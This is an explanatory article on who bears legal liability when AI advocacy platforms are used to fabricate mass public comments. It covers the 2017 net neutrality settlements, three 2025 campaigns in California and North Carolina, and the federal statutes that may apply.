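# Who is liable when AI is used to fabricate mass public comments: the model developer, the platform, the consultant or the client

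## Who takes part in a campaign of fabricated comments, and what does liability mean?

A fabricated comment is a message to a public body that bears the name of a real person who did not authorise it, or of a person who does not exist. In the 2017 US dispute over net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike), the New York Attorney General attributed 9.3 million comments to false identities, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the Administrative Law Review. Fabrication is one form of scaled deception, the sending of large numbers of messages to a public body that misstate who wrote them or how many people hold a view. According to a 2021 post on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security writer Bruce Schneier, investigators caught the 2017 scheme because it was fairly crude, and AI was already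 making it possible to produce convincing comments in bulk.

A campaign of fabricated comments that uses AI involves at least four parties. The client pays for the campaign and gains from its result. The consultant, a public affairs firm or a single practitioner, designs and runs it. The platform sells advocacy software that runs on another company's AI model, so people in the trade often call it a wrapper. The model developer trains the model and sells access to it or releases it. Liability is the legal duty to answer for a wrong, and the law has to divide it among these four parties.

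### How public comment works

Federal agencies in the United States write most of their binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 553, reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule and then let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering the relevant material they submit, the agency issues the rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose.

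The statute does not expressly require agencies to reply to comments, but under the U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, an agency must consider and respond to significant ones. Levin's *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025) explains this duty as a way to ensure that agencies actually consider the comments. Courts commonly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies may pass over comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five justices put a federal air pollution plan on hold because the agency had given no reasoned response to a concern that commenters had raised. Levin notes that the four dissenters thought only one comment in a voluminous file had raised the concern, and that it had done so ambiguously.

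A comment's legal weight comes from its argument, and copies add none. *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, a guide for users of the federal comment website, states, "The comment process is not a vote". Federal practice is largely consistent with this. Xie, in *GSA Moving to Deal with Mass and Fake Comments*, reports a study of 1,000 mass comment campaigns at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency answered the vast majority of them but made few of the requested changes in its final rules. Some scholars would give the number of comments more weight, since the statute invites "views" as well as data. A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously.

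The number of comments matters more before state and local boards, which work under their own procedural laws and often include elected politicians, who read letters partly as a measure of public feeling. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine in *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the system relies on commenting taking some effort, and that AI can cut that effort to zero. Where a board must decide what serves "the public interest", it can even formally base its decision on opposition. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that an Ohio board cited that standard amid local opposition when it refused a permit for a solar farm that met all other legal requirements, although many of the hostile comments appeared to be fabricated.

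It is hard to establish how far the volume of comments alone decides an outcome. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against a proposal for fees on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails sent through an AI advocacy platform. Insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report reprinted by Government Technology. But the local newsroom LAist reported that a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and that some members gave that threat as a reason for voting no.

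A false name can also mislead an agency about a rule's effects, even in a single comment. The federal guide encourages people to describe how a rule would affect them personally. A letter from a pensioner who cannot afford a new water heater is a small piece of evidence about the rule's cost, and that evidence is false if the pensioner never wrote the letter.

### Form letters, AI help, hidden sponsors and fabrication

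Complaints about "fake comments" run together several practices that the law treats very differently.

The form letter is the oldest way to produce comments in bulk. An association, union or conservation group drafts a text, and its members sign and send it. This is lawful and common, and each signature is genuine. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedure, calls this a mass comment campaign. It treats the volume mainly as a problem of workload and of finding the useful information among the comments.

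Campaigns that once gave willing supporters a form letter can now use AI to help them write individual messages. CiviClick's *Advocate Acquisition, Lead Generation for Public Affairs Campaigns* (2026), a guide from the platform used in the Southern California campaign, advises asking each supporter for one sentence about how a proposal would affect them and using the answer to generate a unique message. If the supporter reads the message and sends it, nobody has lied. Other features come closer to deception. OneClickPolitics' *Comprehensive digital advocacy solutions* advertises AI that writes several versions of a campaign email, and a tool that rotates subject lines and message bodies so that legislative staff are less likely to flag them as form letters. Even if the signatories are real and hold the opinion, the variation conceals that one author wrote for all of them.

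Hidden sponsorship, or astroturfing, misrepresents who is behind a campaign. The people who write in may be sincere, but the public body doesn't learn that an interested company paid to recruit them. The money can pass through an intermediate group. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that the oil company gave about $150,000 to a business association in the same quarter that the association campaigned against a heater rule. The association had paid an AI software company that sent at least 85 letters, and did not answer questions about what Chevron's money was for. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reported that the camera company Flock got help from a group that uses AI to rally support and that critics accuse of astroturfing. Concealing a sponsor is often lawful unless a lobbying or campaign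 disclosure rule requires the sponsor to be named.

Fabrication differs from all of these because the person named on the comment never agreed to it or never existed. Whether a human or an AI model wrote the text does not determine whether a comment is fabricated. A single campaign may also combine these practices, with a hidden sponsor, some willing signatories and invented consent for the rest.

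It is not always clear whether someone consented to a comment filed in their name. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* records that the 2017 net neutrality file included comments from people who "unwittingly gave permission". Someone who ticks a box to enter a prize draw, and whose name then appears under a letter on broadband policy, has agreed to something, but hardly to sending that letter. The same article concluded in 2022 that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were not yet a crisis for federal regulation. However, it drew on interviews with agency staff from 2020, before chatbots were in general use, and it concerned federal rulemaking, where the number of comments matters least.

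The four practices can look identical to the agency receiving the comments. Planning Magazine reports that the Southern California air district contacted about 175 senders to ask whether they had really written their comments. Five replied, and three of them said they had not.

### The chain from client to model developer

The client pays for the campaign and has the most to gain from its result, such as a defeated rule or an approved permit. It knows what it ordered and what its consultant reported back, but it may not know how any single letter was produced. Under its contract, it can demand proof of consent before it pays, or end the campaign. Outsiders often cannot identify the client. Matt Klink, the consultant in the Southern California campaign, did not answer when reporters asked who had paid for it.

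The consultant supplies the plan: the message, the targets, the timetable and the choice of vendors. Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*, a sponsored interview, gives an insider account of the division of labour. The platform's chief executive credits Klink with raising the money. Klink says that the aim was real emails from real voters, and that the platform said what results it would guarantee and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. Such guarantees are commercially normal, but they put pressure on whoever has to find the last few thousand names. The consultant accepts the guaranteed number when it hires the platform, and is well placed to ask how the platform reached it.

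The platform supplies the software that produces letters in the names of people on a list. Some platforms also supply the people. CiviClick offers clients access to a database of 58 million online activists, and for the Southern California campaign it contacted more than half a million residents. Pricing varies. On its *Advocate acquisition* page, for example, FiscalNote offers to charge clients only for supporters who take action, and promises address verification and fraud detection. Because the platform combines the names with the text, its records can show who clicked, when, and whether anyone approved the letter before it was sent. It can also hold a message until the named person confirms it.

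The model developer supplies the text and usually charges by the amount processed. It can see from the platform's requests that one account has asked for thousands of similar letters, but not whether the supposed senders authorised them. A request for a letter from a retired teacher who opposes a heater fee reads the same whether or not the teacher agreed. The developer can train the model to refuse openly fraudulent requests, and it can suspend a customer. If it has released the model for anyone to download and run, it sees no requests and has no account to suspend.

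*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four parties in an AI supply chain: the developer, the deployer who adapts the model, the user who puts it to work and the recipient who experiences the result. Developers know their models' weaknesses and users know how the models are used, but nobody knows both. The paper proposes keeping the user primarily responsible and giving the others a share of responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) adds that one general model serves so many purposes that rules aimed at the model may miss where risk arises.

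Both arguments fit fabricated comments, but Reed and colleagues worry mainly about AI that acts in ways nobody foresaw, and that is seldom how a letter comes to be sent in a stranger's name. A person or firm put the name on the list, with or without the stranger's consent.

Other suppliers provide personal data or deliver messages. Data brokers compile and sell names, addresses and contact details, often from public records and commercial sources. Lead generators are marketing firms that collect people's details, typically through online offers, and in these campaigns sell them as the details of supposed signatories. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million over the 2017 net neutrality comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Email and phone carriers deliver the messages and can block traffic when they detect unusual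 volume or a forged sending address, but they have no record of who consented to what.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a company that would lose sales under a proposed rule pays a consultant $300,000 to generate opposition. The consultant pays a platform $120,000 to produce and send 20,000 letters. The platform buys the text from a model developer. At 300 tokens a letter and $10 per million tokens, the 6 million tokens cost $60, excluding the small charge for the platform's instructions to the model. Of the 20,000 people named as senders, 12,000 authorised their letters and 8,000 did not.

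| Party | Receives | Passes on | Keeps, before its own costs | Share of the client's $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | $300,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 | 60% |
| Platform | $120,000 | $60 | $119,940 | 39.98% |
| Model developer | $60 | – | $60 | 0.02% |

Averaged over all the letters, the client pays $15 for each one, and the developer receives 0.3 cents of that. The 8,000 fabricated letters therefore account for $120,000 of the client's money, of which the developer receives $24. Most of the legal outcome depends on who knew about the fabricated letters, and the example does not include that information.

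### The legal terms

Civil liability means being answerable to a person or public authority that sues, and it usually results in an order to pay money or change conduct. The claimant normally has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Criminal liability means being subject to punishment, which for individuals can include prison. Ordinarily only the state can prosecute, and it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A state attorney general can often bring civil cases too, so a government lawsuit over comments is not necessarily criminal.

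A party is primarily liable for its own unlawful act. If the platform sends 8,000 letters under names it had no right to use, and a statute forbids that, the platform is primarily liable. A party is secondarily liable when it helped, induced or controlled someone else who acted unlawfully. The consultant might be secondarily liable for urging the platform on, or the developer for supplying the text. Helpers are usually liable only if they had some awareness of the wrong. A party that controls the wrongdoer can be liable even without that awareness, as an employer generally is for what its employees do in the course of their work.

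Most rules also require a particular state of mind. Lawyers arrange these in a ladder, from most to least blameworthy, and the invented platform could stand on any rung:

- Intent: its manager sets out to use the names of people who never replied, in order to reach the target.
- Knowledge: the manager has another aim, such as keeping to the schedule, but has seen that 8,000 records show no consent and sends the letters anyway.
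- Recklessness: the manager is aware of a serious risk that many names are false, and goes ahead regardless.
- Negligence: the manager never thinks about it, although a reasonably careful firm would have checked.

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true, and courts often treat it as knowledge. An example is a manager who believes that the consent records are probably empty and tells staff not to open them for that reason. Strict liability, by contrast, does not depend on carelessness or intent. A familiar example is a manufacturer that must pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was.

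A liable party may have to pay damages, penalties or disgorgement. Damages compensate a victim for a loss, so someone must prove that loss. Penalties punish and deter, generally go to the state, and may be charged per violation. Under a hypothetical statute with a penalty of $100 per fabricated comment, the 8,000 letters would cost $800,000 even if nobody lost money. Disgorgement takes away what the wrongdoer gained. If it covered all receipts from the fabricated letters, before expenses, the consultant would hand over $72,000, the platform $47,976 and the model developer $24. The client received no fee. Its gain is the value to it of the rule's defeat, which a court would have to estimate and trace to the letters.

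## Who has been made to pay in the cases so far?

The 2017 net neutrality campaign has led to payments of about $5 million, nearly all from lead generators. The broadband companies that funded the campaign paid nothing, and neither did their lobbying firm. Three later campaigns, in Southern California, the San Francisco Bay Area and North Carolina, used advocacy platforms that advertise AI. These campaigns led to complaints and calls for an investigation, but no penalty, settlement or lawsuit had become public by mid-2026.

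### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. After a multi-year investigation, New York Attorney General Letitia James reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to an extract in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, the investigators worked from tens of thousands of internal emails and planning documents, as well as invoices, bank records and hundreds of millions of data records.

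Fake comments supported both sides of the dispute. A campaign paid for by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, according to Arbel's 2021 report for the Associated Press, *New York Attorney General*. A 19-year-old in California filed more than 7.7 million comments against repeal. Another 1.6 million comments against it, many with postal addresses outside the United States, came from a source that investigators did not identify. These last two batches total 9.3 million, the number of comments that the Attorney General attributed to false identities.

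The client in the industry campaign was Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main cable, wireless and telecoms trade associations. It spent $4.2 million generating the comments. Three of the country's largest broadband companies supplied most of the campaign's funding, and the group's lobbying firm coordinated the lead generators, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. If the $4.2 million covered both the comments and the letters, each message cost about 47 cents.

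The organisers mainly wanted a large number of comments. Law & Crime quotes the Attorney General's finding that they hoped to give Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One industry executive, a former FCC chair, emailed members of the group's executive committee about getting the comments in so that Pai could talk about how many people supported the repeal.

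### Co-registration and the invented consent

The campaign found signatories mostly through co-registration, a marketing technique in which a company attaches its own request to somebody else's promotional offer. A consumer who types a name and contact details into a website to claim a discount or gift card, or to enter a prize draw, also sees a request to join the campaign against the net neutrality rules. If the consumer agrees, the lead generator records the consent and sells the record, and a contractor turns it into a comment.

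Law & Crime reports that co-registration accounted for nearly 80% of the industry campaign's fake comments. The rest were supposed to come from people who responded to online advertisements. The promotional offers ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products.

But nearly every lead generator in this campaign made up the consent. Arbel explains that they took names and addresses they had already collected and told their customers that those people had agreed to join.

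BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one chain of subcontractors. Broadband for America gave the work to a political consultancy, the consultancy brought in a second company, and that company turned to a small Californian firm that sold online advertising. BuzzFeed News had earlier identified that firm as LCX Digital. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments filed in their names, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names and contact details from breached data that appeared online in 2016. Most of the other 100,000 or so came from records that LCX had supplied to one of the intermediary companies a year earlier, for comments in a different FCC proceeding.

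The lead generators knew about the fraud because they committed it. It is less clear how much the firms above them could see. A copied name with a false consent record looks much like a genuine one, but a buyer could have checked. The intermediary had already received the 100,000 reused records, so comparing the old file with the new one would have revealed the overlap. Since none of LCX's 1.5 million supposed supporters had agreed, calls to a few dozen of them would probably have exposed the problem. One comment in the industry campaign bore the name of Kenneth Langsam of New York State, who had died seven years earlier.

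### The six settlements

James's office announced settlements with three lead generators on the day it published the report. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000.

Three more companies settled in May 2023, on terms reported by Insurance Journal (2023). LCX and its principals agreed to pay $400,000 to New York and $100,000 to San Diego's district attorney. Lead ID and its principal settled with New York for $30,000. Ifficient agreed to pay $63,750 to New York and $21,250 to Colorado. These settlements total $615,000, bringing the amount for all six companies to just over $5 million.

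Fluent's payment of $3.7 million works out to roughly 77 cents for each of its 4.8 million fake net neutrality comments.

| Company | Fake comments or responses, net neutrality | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3,700,000 | $0.77 |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 | up to $2.20 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 | $0.46 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | $0.33 |
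| Ifficient | more than 840,000 | $85,000 | $0.10 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | $0.02 |

Most of these companies paid less per fabrication when their other campaigns are counted. LCX also fabricated responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal bureau that manages offshore energy, which lowers its payment from 33 cents to 21 cents per fabrication. Lead ID fabricated more than half a million other responses between 2017 and 2019, which lowers its payment to about 1.5 cents. The three companies that settled in 2021 had together worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, in which Fluent and React2Media were responsible for millions of fake comments and messages.

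The amounts paid vary too widely to reflect a standard rate per comment. LCX and Lead ID each fabricated 1.5 million responses for the net neutrality campaign, yet LCX paid nearly 17 times as much. Each amount combines penalties with disgorgement, so a company that earned more from the fraud could expect to pay more. Authorities often also consider what a company can afford. The published totals do not show how much either factor mattered here.

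The settlements come to about 59 cents for each of the industry campaign's 8.5 million fake comments. Broadband for America, which had decided to spend $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 49 cents per comment, contributed nothing to the settlements. The lead generators and Ifficient paid slightly more than the campaign's entire budget, but they had also earned money from many other campaigns, so it is hard to say whether the fraud was still profitable for them.

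A fixed penalty of $100 per comment, the hypothetical rate used in the previous section, would have brought the total for 8.5 million comments to $850 million. A small advertising firm could not pay its share of that, though a large broadband company might be able to.

Ifficient's settlement is unusual because the company was an intermediary. It hired other lead generators and passed more than 840,000 of their fake responses to its client. Insurance Journal does not report whether Ifficient knew the responses were fake. If it did not, its position was similar to that of the lobbying firm, which also relied on names from suppliers and paid nothing. Because Ifficient settled, no court had to decide how much an intermediary must know before New York law makes it liable.

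The money from the 2023 settlements went to public authorities, and the reported terms include no compensation for the people whose names the companies used. The 2021 agreements also required Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media to reform how they run advocacy campaigns.

### Why the broadband companies paid nothing

James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the lead generators' fraud, so it did not find that they had violated New York law. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports more broadly that the companies had broken no laws, but the finding concerned only New York law and rested on a lack of evidence about what the companies knew.

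James's office found that the campaign's organisers had ignored several significant warning signs about whether the comments were authentic, and that poor oversight of the lead generators had made fraud easier. The organisers had also hidden the industry's involvement. The office said this conduct raised "serious concerns" but did not seek a penalty for it.

Ignoring a red flag can be careless, reckless or wilfully blind, depending on how the person understood it at the time. Statutes differ on whether any of these is enough to make a client liable. The layers of subcontractors also made clients less likely to know directly about the fraud. In the LCX chain, two companies stood between Broadband for America and the firm that copied the names. A client in that position may never see the evidence of fraud unless it asks.

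Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that had warned about fake comments in May 2017, called for criminal charges against the people who committed the fraud and those who paid for it. Greer also said Congress should strengthen the law if it was insufficient, Route Fifty reports. The investigation continued after the 2021 report, but the 2023 settlements were again with suppliers.

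The Attorney General's recommendations would have put more responsibility on the organisers of future campaigns. James's office said that advocacy groups should make sure they have valid consent before filing a comment for someone, and that agencies should hold both the groups and their vendors to account. It also proposed that intermediaries disclose their own identity, and that of anyone who helped them, with each comment. Finally, it urged lawmakers to strengthen the laws against impersonation and to prohibit deceptive and unauthorised comments, which suggests that it saw gaps in the law it was enforcing.

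The FCC had voted for repeal on December 14, 2017, more than three years before the first settlements, so none of this came in time to affect its decision.

### The student who acted alone

The 19-year-old in California was a college student who used made-up identities, according to the extract in beSpacific. The student filed more fake comments than any of the six companies that settled, without the personal data those companies had. At the time, the FCC's website had few if any measures to stop automated submissions.

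The settlements cover only the companies and their principals, so the student paid nothing under them. All of the industry campaign's 8.5 million fake comments used the details of real people, who, unlike invented people, could complain of being impersonated. Fake comments misled the FCC about public opinion whether the names were real or invented, but the payments so far have all come from companies that used or passed on real people's names.

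### Southern California: 20,000 emails and an unnamed client

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed two rules to move the region from gas heaters to electric ones. Sales targets for electric heat pumps would have risen from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% by 2036, according to Takemura's report for the news site Canary Media, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs.

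The fees suggest what a client might gain from defeating the rules. A manufacturer that paid the fee on a hypothetical 100,000 gas appliances a year would have owed between $5 million and $50 million annually. Homeowners also had money at stake, since manufacturers would probably have passed the fees on, and some opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes for electric heating.

The consultant Matt Klink hired the platform CiviClick to generate opposition to the rules before the board voted them down 7 to 5. In the sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, Klink said there was a second round of outreach because the district amended the rules halfway through and staff said the first emails concerned the old version. The second round produced three times as many emails as the first, so if the total was 20,000, roughly 5,000 came from the first round and 15,000 from the second.

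CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in the same interview that the half a million residents it contacted came from its own database of advocates. CiviClick therefore supplied Klink with software and also did the work that lead generators had done in the net neutrality campaign. The 20,000 messages amount to about one for every 25 people contacted.

It is still unclear who paid for the emails, or how much. Clevinger's remark that Klink "raised the money" may mean that several companies or groups contributed. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but Sempra is one of the firm's more than 100 clients, and being a client does not show that it funded the emails.

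In the sponsored interview, Klink said that CiviClick's work had "made the ultimate difference". But after the Los Angeles Times began asking questions, Klink called the campaign part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, according to the newspaper's report in Government Technology. The two accounts could matter if a court had to decide how much of the client's gain came from the emails.

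Several details made the district's staff suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Multiple messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, Takemura reports. The shared address shows that CiviClick's system sent the messages, but not whether the named people had approved them, since a platform can also send mail from its own address for willing supporters. When the district contacted supposed senders, only five replied, too few for it to draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

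CiviClick denies that it sent any email without consent. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, but confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that supported the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe. Clevinger had said in the sponsored interview that the campaign used personalised messages and avoided standard form letters. That is consistent with AI use but does not prove it, because software can also personalise a letter by filling in a template or adding a sentence the supporter wrote. If Clevinger is right that the company did not use AI in the campaign, no model developer was involved.

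In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate an AI astroturf campaign. In their letter, which the Sierra Club sent and described in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), they raised the possibility that false comments had misrepresented public opinion. The Sierra Club noted that it was still unknown who had funded the campaign, whose names it had used without consent and whether anyone had broken California law. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura's article appeared that spring.

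Responses since then have mostly concerned future comments. The air district told Planning Magazine that it was refining its comment process, and one option was to require human verification for every submission. A California State Assembly committee considered amendments to a bill that would make it unlawful to falsely represent that a person had engaged with government.

The Southern California emails have not led to any penalty so far, but they still could. The first net neutrality settlements came almost four years after the comments, and at that pace a settlement over the emails would come in about 2029. New York's investigators had the net neutrality companies' internal emails, invoices and bank records, while the air district had to rely mainly on the messages themselves and five replies. With access to CiviClick's consent records and Klink's contracts, investigators could probably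 establish who had agreed to send a letter and who had paid for it.

### The Bay Area: a named sponsor and disowned letters

A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were also considering air pollution rules. Members of the regional air district's board received emails opposing the rules through Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI. The Bay Area Council, a business association, had organised the group behind the emails, the Common Sense Coalition.

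According to the Sierra Club, the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the emails bore the names of people who had not consented. One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." The known fabrications are few, but the evidence is fairly direct because the people named on the emails have denied sending them. The organiser is also known, unlike Klink's client in Southern California.

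The source of the organiser's money is less certain. During this campaign, Chevron appears to have paid the same association the $150,000 mentioned in the previous section. The purpose of that payment is unknown, so it does not establish that Chevron funded the emails, let alone that it knew about any forged ones. In their March 2026 letter, the officials asked for an investigation of this campaign as well.

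### North Carolina: emails that backfired

In North Carolina, the company that stood to benefit was known from the start. Williams, an energy company based in Oklahoma, wanted to expand its Transco gas pipeline through Forsyth County and nearby areas. Only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could authorise the project, but supporters and opponents both wanted local governments' backing because it could be taken for the backing of local voters.

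Emails in favour of the pipeline began reaching the county's seven commissioners in early July 2025. According to *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025), one commissioner, Dan Besse, estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 were sent in all. They were nearly identical, some arrived at 3 a.m., and one came from an address that began with "sexdemon". Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, replied to some of the supposed senders. Those who answered said they had not sent the messages, and some had never heard of the project.

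Williams gave two accounts of how the emails were sent. An unnamed company representative wrote that residents had sent them from a web page, where they could check a draft first, and that some might have forgotten doing so. Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners in August that the company had asked unnamed "groups" to contact them. When Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to a specific message about the pipeline, Atchie replied that they had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure".

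If Atchie was right, the senders had agreed in general terms to support energy projects, and someone else then decided what they would say about this one. That is better than no consent at all, as with LCX's copied names. But a person who supports reliable energy has not necessarily agreed to endorse a particular pipeline, and may well deny having written a letter about it.

CiviClick delivered these emails too. Clevinger told Soraghan that another company, which Clevinger would not name, had used the platform on behalf of Williams. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone. We're a conduit," Clevinger said, and compared the question to asking an airline's chief executive about an in-flight film. Williams suggested that CiviClick could provide contact details for the sender of each message. Clevinger did not respond when asked about that suggestion.

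This is a much smaller role than the one Clevinger had described in California, where CiviClick contacted half a million people from its own database. Both accounts could be true, because a platform may sell software to one customer and a full campaign to another. The difference matters for liability because a company that only transmits messages may know little about how its customer obtained the names, while a company that recruits the senders itself should have a record of what each agreed to.

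It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the North Carolina emails. Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) concludes that Williams paid for an AI service to deceive local officials. It reports that CiviClick advertises an AI message generator and claims that its output is 86% less likely to be flagged as a form email. But the emails were nearly identical, which such a generator is supposed to prevent, so they are weak evidence that anyone used it.

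Williams could apparently end the campaign whenever it wanted. Martin told Carolina Political Review that the emails stopped the same day Martin confronted a company representative and demanded an end to them. Atchie also told the commissioners that Williams had asked the groups to stop. A client with that much influence could presumably have asked for proof of consent before the emails went out.

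Williams may have lost some political support because of the campaign. Besse had doubted that even four of the seven commissioners would vote for a resolution against the project. On August 28 the board, which had a 4–3 Republican majority, voted unanimously to urge federal officials to deny a permit unless they resolved its safety and environmental concerns. Martin said the emails had made people wonder whether they could believe the company. But the emails were not the only reason for the vote, and Soraghan thought federal approval was still likely.

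### Outcomes by role

If CiviClick or Speak4 used an AI model in any of these campaigns, no one has publicly identified its developer. "No known penalty" in the table means that none was known as of mid-2026.

| Role | Net neutrality, 2017 | Southern California, 2025 | Bay Area, 2025 | North Carolina, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Broadband for America and its funders paid nothing | Not identified | Common Sense Coalition, organised by the Bay Area Council: no known penalty | Williams: no known penalty, but the county board voted against it |
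| Consultant or lobbying firm | Lobbying firm paid nothing | Matt Klink: no known penalty | Not identified | Unnamed company acting for Williams: no known penalty |
| Platform | Not identified | CiviClick: no known penalty | Speak4: no known penalty | CiviClick: no known penalty |
| Lead generators | Five companies agreed to pay $4.93 million | No separate firm identified | Not identified | Not identified |
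| Intermediary between lead generators and their customers | Ifficient agreed to pay $85,000 | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |
| Model developer | Not identified | Not identified; CiviClick denies using AI | Not identified | Not identified |
| Person acting alone | Student paid nothing under the settlements | – | – | – |

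## Which laws forbid fabricating public comments?

Legislators had other kinds of fraud in mind when they wrote most of the laws that apply to fabricated comments. These laws differ in whom a defendant must deceive, whether the defendant must be seeking money, and what the defendant must know. In 2026 California passed a statute specifically targeting false participation in government, but it applies only when someone uses AI.

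In the invented example from the first section, the platform sent 20,000 letters, 8,000 of which bore the names of people who had not authorised them. Suppose the platform's manager had seen that 8,000 records showed no consent and sent the letters anyway.

### Federal crimes

The federal false statements law (18 U.S.C. § 1001) applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false. The Justice Department also accepts that "willfully" means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The law applies even if nobody believed the statement or lost money because of it. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

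If the letters went to a federal agency, each of the 8,000 contains at least one false statement, that the person named at the bottom sent it. The manager knew this. It is less certain that the falsehood was material, meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. The defence would argue that an agency must weigh a comment's reasoning regardless of who wrote it, and that comments are not votes. A prosecutor could reply that a forged letter about a pensioner's heating bills is false evidence of what the rule would cost. That reply is weaker for a letter that only repeats a general argument.

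Section 1001 is narrower in Congress, where it covers only administrative matters and formal investigations or reviews. It mostly doesn't cover ordinary letters urging members to take a position, so it probably doesn't cover the half a million fake letters that the 2017 broadband campaign sent to Congress.

Using a real person's name can add a second federal crime, aggravated identity theft. Section 1028A imposes a mandatory extra two years in prison on someone who knowingly uses another person's identity without lawful authority during certain felonies, including false statements. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited this crime to cases where the misuse of identity is at the crux of the wrongdoing, as it plainly is when someone forges a comment. The defendant must also know that the name belongs to a real person, so the crime does not cover invented people.

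Section 371 makes it a crime to conspire to defraud the United States or one of its agencies. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court held that defrauding the government includes obstructing one of its lawful functions by deceit, even if the government loses no money or property. The prosecutor must prove an agreement to do this and at least one act to carry it out. In 2018 federal prosecutors charged a Russian company under section 371, accusing it of funding the Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans online. The trial judge allowed the charge to go ahead, but the Justice Department dropped the case against the company before trial.

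Section 371 fits the example well if the consultant also knew about the 8,000 letters and agreed that the platform should send them to a federal agency. The client is guilty only if it joined the agreement. A person acting alone cannot conspire, so the law would not cover someone like the student who filed 7.7 million comments in 2017.

Wire fraud carries a much longer maximum sentence, normally 20 years, but it requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to treat a government's regulatory choices as property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the defendants lied in applications for Louisiana video poker licences. The Court held that the state's power to decide who gets a licence was not property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court also rejected the theory that a defendant commits wire fraud merely by depriving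 someone of information they need to make an economic decision.

A client that defeats a rule by deception therefore has not taken the agency's property. This is true even when the rule would have raised money, as with the proposed fees on gas heaters in Southern California, because nobody owes a fee that the board has not adopted.

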